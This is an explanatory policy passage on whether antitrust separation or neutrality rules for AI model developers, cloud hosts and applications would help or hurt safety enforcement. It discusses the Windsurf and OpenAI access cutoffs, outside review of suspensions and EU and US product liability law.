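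Language models are also harder to test than telephones. An engineer can measure how much voltage a telephone puts on the line, and the next telephone of the same model should behave much the same. Testers can't try every request that people might send to a language model, and their results stop applying once someone removes the model's refusals. A registration system for AI would therefore have to keep checking how the host runs the model.

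AI developers also have better evidence of danger than AT&T had. British and American government testers have watched models break into simulated company networks, while AT&T struggled for years to find real damage from customers' equipment. These tests support keeping the most dangerous models on servers where somebody can block misuse, but they don't show that the developer has to own or run those servers. Microsoft, for example, shut out thieves who misused OpenAI's models on Azure.

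## Proposals to separate model developers, cloud companies and applications

The US government broke up AT&T only after decades of trying to regulate its behavior. Several researchers want lawmakers to act much sooner with AI. Some favor structural separation, which bars one company from owning two linked stages of a supply chain. Others favor a neutrality rule, which lets a company own both stages but requires it to treat competitors as well as it treats itself.

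These proposals usually divide AI into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Stucke and Ezrachi write in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that no company in a competitive market would operate on more than one layer. That seems too strict, since many competitive industries include firms that make their own parts. The effect on safety depends heavily on which layers a law separates.

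### What the proposals would split

AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several possible splits. A law could keep cloud companies out of the market for models, keep model companies out of other AI markets, or stop chip designers from investing in model developers. The list includes no legal text.

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) focuses on separating cloud companies from the businesses that build models and applications. It compares this to a 1906 law that stopped American railroads from carrying the goods of companies they partly owned. A cloud company would sell computing power much as a utility sells electricity, and would have no models of its own to favor.

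*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, turns this idea into a draft bill. Starting twelve months after the bill became law, a cloud provider could not "own, control, or have a beneficial interest in" a business that "develops, sells or otherwise makes available" an AI model. The ban also covers AI applications and most other software sold as an online service. The only exception is for AI that a cloud company uses solely to improve its own operations.

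Read literally, the bill would force Amazon to give up its own models and stop AWS from selling Claude through Bedrock. The Bedrock ban would apply even if Amazon had no stake in Anthropic, because AWS would be making a model available. AWS could still rent machines to Anthropic. The bill doesn't cover private clouds, so Meta could keep building data centers for its own use.

For models and applications, *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes a neutrality rule instead of a split. OpenAI could keep ChatGPT, but it couldn't give ChatGPT better access to its models than it gave a similar outside customer.

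The ban on investments by chip designers is less narrow than it looks, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also design AI chips. It seems aimed mainly at Nvidia, which has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would also prohibit the other three companies' investments in the two developers unless the law exempted them.

### The argument for separation

Suppose a start-up uses Claude to find flaws in its customers' software. Anthropic's classifiers start blocking many of the start-up's requests, and a month later Anthropic launches a similar product. Anthropic may have had a good reason for the blocking, because a request to find a flaw looks similar whether the user wants to repair the flaw or exploit it. It may also have wanted to hurt a competitor. The evidence would be in its logs and classifier settings, which it can't publish without helping attackers.

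This invented case contains the main steps of the argument for separation. A developer sells something its customers can't easily replace, and it also sells products that compete with theirs. To enforce safety, it needs the power to block requests, slow down accounts and cut customers off, often quickly and for reasons it keeps secret. It could use the same power to damage a competitor. Outsiders see only that a customer has lost access, so they can't tell whether the motive was safety or competition.

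A regulator could investigate each case of suspected favoritism, but it would need the confidential evidence and the expertise to judge it. Narechania and Sitaraman add that customers may be afraid to report a company they depend on. They consider separation much easier to enforce, because the regulator would only have to check whether a company owns a forbidden business. A developer that sold no applications would have none to favor, so nobody would need to work out its motives.

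Separation removes a developer's motive to favor its own applications, but the developer could still favor a customer it had invested in or one that paid for special treatment. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that a separated company could still choose its customers unfairly, and they see nondiscrimination rules as a complement to separation.

### Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI

Windsurf made a popular coding tool that relied heavily on Claude. In early May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for about $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose direct access to Claude models within five days. Some frustrated users left for competing tools, according to Ramzanali and Rajan.

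Anthropic's spokesperson said the company was saving its capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned limited computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Anthropic had another reason to cut Windsurf's access, because Windsurf competed with its own coding tool, Claude Code.

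OpenAI never completed the purchase. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other staff, and the AI company Cognition bought the rest of the company. By November Windsurf was offering Claude again. The restored access fits Kaplan's explanation better than it fits a plan to destroy a rival coding tool, since Windsurf still competed with Claude Code. But a start-up with less money might not have survived the interruption.

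In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, dates the announcement to August 1. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5, breaching terms that prohibit customers from using Claude to develop competing products. OpenAI answered that testing other companies' models was standard practice and helped improve safety, and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*.

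OpenAI's tests had included requests about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation, as well as coding and writing. Anthropic promised to keep access open for "benchmarking and safety evaluations", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. That is a sensible exception, but Anthropic decides what counts as a safety evaluation. A developer could use the results of one test both to make its model safer and to make it more competitive.

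A similar dispute followed in January 2026, when Anthropic stopped xAI from using Claude through Cursor, another coding tool. xAI was a customer of Cursor, which was a customer of Anthropic.

These cases show that a developer will cut off a customer for commercial reasons. Anthropic openly gave commercial and contractual reasons each time, and supporters of separation have not documented a developer using safety as a pretext in any of these disputes. It is still plausible that a developer would do so, and the safety powers described elsewhere in this reference would make that easy.

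Separating models from applications would also have prevented some disputes but not others. OpenAI couldn't have tried to buy Windsurf, so that dispute wouldn't have arisen. But Anthropic would still have had the same reason to cut off OpenAI and xAI, because they compete with it in making models.

More customers may soon be in Windsurf's position. According to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), developers are moving into applications because they need the revenue to pay for their data centers. In February 2026 Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work, and shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell software and information to those professions, fell sharply because investors feared a new competitor. The fall doesn't show that Anthropic would treat the two companies unfairly as customers.

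Anthropic's terms prohibit customers from using Claude to build "a competing product or service" without approval, which Anthropic could apply to almost any coding or legal application. The passages Brookings quotes from Google's and OpenAI's terms are much narrower, prohibiting only competing models, though Brookings groups all three companies' terms together.

Brookings doubts that losing access to one developer's model would currently destroy many application companies, because they can switch to another leading developer or to a cheap Chinese open-weight model. It still sees a real risk to competition and supports a neutrality rule. It opposes banning developers from the applications market because their skills and resources can benefit customers there. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, although it says they don't influence its findings.

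A customer cut off for commercial reasons is harmed less if it can switch to another model, but switching also weakens safety enforcement. A coding company that loses Claude can move to a Chinese model, and a ransomware gang banned for safety reasons can do the same. Selling through several hosts has a similar effect. If Anthropic bans a small customer from its own service, that customer can try Bedrock, where Anthropic can't see what it does.

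### The case for leaving the partnerships alone

In *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) argues that regulators are trying to punish harms that haven't happened. He sees the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI as an efficient division of labor. OpenAI was good at developing models but needed enormous amounts of money and computing power. Microsoft had both, and committed about $13 billion.

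Without Microsoft, OpenAI might have remained a little-known start-up, because ordinary venture capital investors might not have taken such a large risk. Barnett warns that if regulators obstruct partnerships like this one, they will cause the concentration they want to prevent, because only the biggest technology companies will be able to afford to develop models.

Barnett also argues that Microsoft couldn't lock competitors out, because the partnership became less exclusive over time. At first, OpenAI had to use Azure for all its cloud computing. In January 2025 the companies reduced this requirement to a right of first refusal, and in October they removed that too. OpenAI also bought computing power from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Microsoft invested in OpenAI's competitors, such as Mistral and Inflection, which Barnett interprets as a hedge because Microsoft was unsure which developers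 would succeed.

This is a good argument against banning every investment by a cloud company, but a weaker defense of everything a cloud company does after investing. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a Federal Trade Commission investigation that found one big cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips to serve a large developer it had partnered with. An efficient partnership can still be unfair to a third company. Barnett's evidence about OpenAI's contracts also has little bearing on Google, which owns both Gemini and the cloud that sells it.

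Meyers and Bourreau (2025) judged in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* that the big cloud companies' influence on competition in AI had so far been positive on balance, because they made it easier for new developers to start. They also saw a risk that open services would close later, and they recommended examining each case on its facts. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, as did French and Belgian regulators.

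### Who would hold the controls

Most of this debate is about prices, investment and innovation. The proposals would also change who can enforce safety, and their supporters seldom work through the consequences. The table lists these consequences for each split, using Claude on Bedrock as the starting point.

| Arrangement | See use | Block use | Update safeguards | Withdraw access | Check integrity | Likely effect on safety |
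|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock today | AWS | AWS, with classifiers supplied with the model | Anthropic supplies, AWS installs | AWS | Anthropic relies on AWS | Starting point |
| Clouds may not own or sell models | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, on rented machines | Probably better |
| Clouds may sell models but not own developers | Cloud | Cloud | Developer supplies, cloud installs | Cloud | Developer relies on cloud | About the same |
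| Developers may not sell applications | Developer sees requests; application company knows the users | Both | Each updates its own | Both | Developer checks the model, not the application | Mixed |
| Chip designers may not invest in developers | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change | About the same |

Ramzanali's bill could return a lot of control to developers, although he wrote it mainly to improve competition. Anthropic would have to run Claude itself on rented machines, as it already does for Claude Platform on AWS. It could then compare suspicious activity across all its customers, which it can't do while Bedrock's logs stay with AWS.

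Separation would have drawbacks. Some banks choose Bedrock because they want AWS to be the only company that processes their data. If they lost that option, they might rent machines and run an open-weight model themselves, with nobody outside the bank watching for misuse. Developers would also lose the help of capable hosts such as Microsoft, which dealt with the stolen Azure keys.

A split would be a particular problem for Google, which develops Gemini and owns the machines the model runs on. Gemini's developer would have to build its own data centers or rent them from another company, and renting would give more people a chance to steal the model's weights.

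A law that let cloud companies sell models but barred them from owning model developers would not change who does the daily work of enforcement. AWS would still run Bedrock, and Anthropic still couldn't read the prompts. AWS would have less reason to favor one developer, but it might care less about protecting that developer's reputation. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

A law could separate model developers from hosts without ending monitoring. Monitoring suffers when the host keeps the logs and the developer can't learn from them. Google Cloud already lets outside developers scan the logs of their strongest models, and the law could require every host to do the same.

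Separating models from applications is riskier. OpenAI now knows each ChatGPT user's account and past requests. If another company owned ChatGPT, OpenAI would see all of those requests as coming from one business customer. It could still run classifiers on them, but it would need that customer's help to find the person responsible, just as Anthropic needed the software firm's help in the ransomware example. A law could require application companies to send a scrambled identifier for the user with each request, which would restore much of the lost information.

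It would also be hard to decide where a model ends and an application begins. Claude Code is clearly an application, but developers train models to search the web and to write and run programs, so the model itself now does much of the work that an application used to do. A court could take years to decide which of these abilities a developer was allowed to sell.

Stopping Nvidia from investing in developers would hardly affect enforcement, because Nvidia doesn't read prompts or suspend users. Nvidia makes the chips that sign some attestation reports, so a stake in one developer could make that developer's competitors question those reports, but a less drastic rule could deal with that small problem. None of these splits would give anyone control over downloaded weights or a model on a closed military network.

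### Neutrality rules and their safety exceptions

Ramzanali and Rajan's sample text for their neutrality rule would bar a model provider from "any unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among "similarly situated customers", whether in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. The provider couldn't favor its own applications, or companies it had invested in, when computing power was scarce. It also couldn't use a customer's confidential business information to compete with that customer.

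They believe this rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. The rule probably would have made that decision much harder to defend, but Anthropic could have argued that a customer about to join its biggest competitor isn't in a similar situation to other customers. A court would then have had to decide whether that difference mattered.

The rule needs a safety exception, and Ramzanali and Rajan clearly intend one. They recommend exceptions for unlawful activity and for misuse that creates fraud or security risks. But their sample text appears to contain a drafting mistake. It says that nothing in the section shall "be construed to require" a provider to, among other things, "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this means the section doesn't require a developer to protect anyone, but it doesn't say that a developer may refuse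 a customer in order to protect people.

Changing "require" to "prohibit" for that item would fix the grammar but leave the harder problem of how broad to make the exception. A developer could use an exception for anything it calls a security risk as a pretext, but an exception for only proven crimes would force it to keep serving a suspicious customer until after the harm has occurred. A better exception would allow good-faith measures proportionate to the risk, if the developer applies the same standard to its own applications. The FCC made AT&T register its own telephones for much the same reason.

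Ramzanali's neutrality rule for clouds has no safety exception. His summary refers to customers who seek "lawful and reasonable use" of a service, but those words don't appear in the bill's neutrality section. A court would surely reject a ransomware gang's claim that it was similarly situated to a hospital. A security company doing unusual but legal work might win such a claim, and the bill would let an injured customer sue for three times its losses. A cloud company's lawyers might therefore advise it to wait before suspending a customer whose activity looks doubtful.

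The bill requires regulators to complete a proposed rule under which cloud providers would verify the identity of certain foreign customers. This would help investigators find a criminal who rents machines to run an open-weight model. Ramzanali would remove the part of the rule on reporting the training of large models, which some civil society groups had criticized as impractical and unrelated to any proven risk.

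The ban on using customers' confidential information deserves more attention because Anthropic now stores prompts to its strongest models for 30 days, and it could learn a lot from them about how a competitor's product works. A developer could separate its safety staff from its product staff and let an auditor check who had opened the logs. Customers might then object less to the monitoring.

### Published reasons and outside review

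The sample neutrality law would also make developers publish their policies on refusing service. This is easy to do and would let a start-up learn the rules before building a business on somebody else's model. But it wouldn't have helped Windsurf much, because Anthropic already publishes its ban on competing products. A published rule can also be so broad that it permits almost any decision.

Giving each customer specific reasons would be more useful. A developer could tell the customer which rule it had broken, briefly describe the evidence, and state whether the decision was about safety, capacity or competition. It could leave out details that would help an attacker. For a commercial decision, it could also give 90 days' notice instead of the five days Windsurf received. The developer would still have to be able to act at once in an emergency, such as when the customer is a ransomware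 gang.

Customers would then need protection against false emergencies. An independent reviewer could read the confidential logs, compare the case with how the developer treats its own products, and decide within a few days whether the suspension should continue. The suspension would stay in force during the review. If the reviewer found that the developer had invented the safety concern, the developer would have to restore access and pay compensation.

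Outside review of appeals would work best for a few large business customers, because ordinary users file far too many appeals for an outside body to review each one closely within days. The reviewer could examine a random sample of ordinary bans and take individual cases only from companies that compete with the developer. It should not depend on the developer for its appointment or income. Such dependence is a weakness of the appeals system for AI assistants on Android.

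Outside review addresses hidden motives more directly than separation does, and it lets the developer keep its safety powers. But the reviewer must keep secrets and understand the technology. Separation would be the better choice if developers repeatedly ignored or misled a competent reviewer, but nobody has yet tried giving a reviewer this job.

### Liability and control

Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that making cloud or model providers liable for what their customers do could force the providers to screen those customers. Depending on the details of the law, liability can reward a company either for keeping control or for giving it away.

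The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI and software that people use over the internet. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume a defect.

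Under the older rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The new Directive limits this defense while the product remains within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if it can supply software updates, either itself or through another company. It also has control over changes that others make with its authorization or consent. The manufacturer can't use this defense if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

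The Directive's definition of control is much narrower than the five means of enforcement, because it depends mainly on the ability to update. OpenAI doesn't see what Azure's customers ask its models, but it can supply new versions through Microsoft, so it may have control under this definition while knowing almost nothing about how people use them there. This gives developers a reason to demand better information from their hosts.

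Suppose a developer sells a medical assistant, and a year later someone discovers a simple prompt that makes it recommend dangerous doses. If the developer can still update the assistant, it has a strong reason to fix the problem quickly. If it delivered the model to a hospital and can no longer update it, it can argue that the law should judge the assistant by what was reasonable on the day of delivery. Giving up control may therefore put the developer in a safer legal position, even though it leaves patients in more danger.

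The Directive limits this perverse incentive but doesn't remove it. A developer remains liable for defects that existed at delivery, and a court might decide that a medical product nobody can update was defective from the start. A developer that supplies an update isn't responsible if the owner fails to install it. Anyone who substantially modifies a product without the original manufacturer's agreement and then distributes it can become liable as a manufacturer. This could apply to a person who removes a model's refusals and publishes the result, though a claimant would have to identify that person first.

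The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which should protect a hobbyist who releases an open-weight model. It is less clear how courts would treat a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services.

The Directive would also do little for many victims of AI misuse. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, or damage to private property and data. A patient hurt during a ransomware attack might have a claim, but the hospital couldn't recover its own losses under the Directive. The patient would also have to persuade a court that a model was defective because it had helped a criminal.

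American courts apply a different test when a product contains another company's component. States vary, but many follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by judges, lawyers and professors. Under that approach, a component supplier is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm. If the component is sound, the supplier is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product and that integration made the product defective. Courts also disagree about when software counts as a product.

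In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with a claim that Google was liable as a component supplier for the death of her teenage son, which she blamed on Character.AI's chatbot. She alleged that Google played a substantial part in integrating its models into the chatbot. The judge decided only that the claim could proceed, so the ruling doesn't establish that Google did this or was liable.

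The American rule gives developers a reason to stay out of their customers' work. A developer that sends engineers to help a school set up a chatbot, choose its filters and test it on children's questions has participated much more than one that sells API access and never asks what the school is building. That help probably makes the chatbot safer, but it may also make the developer easier to sue. Lawmakers could fix this by not counting reasonable safety work as participation, while keeping developers liable when they do that work badly.
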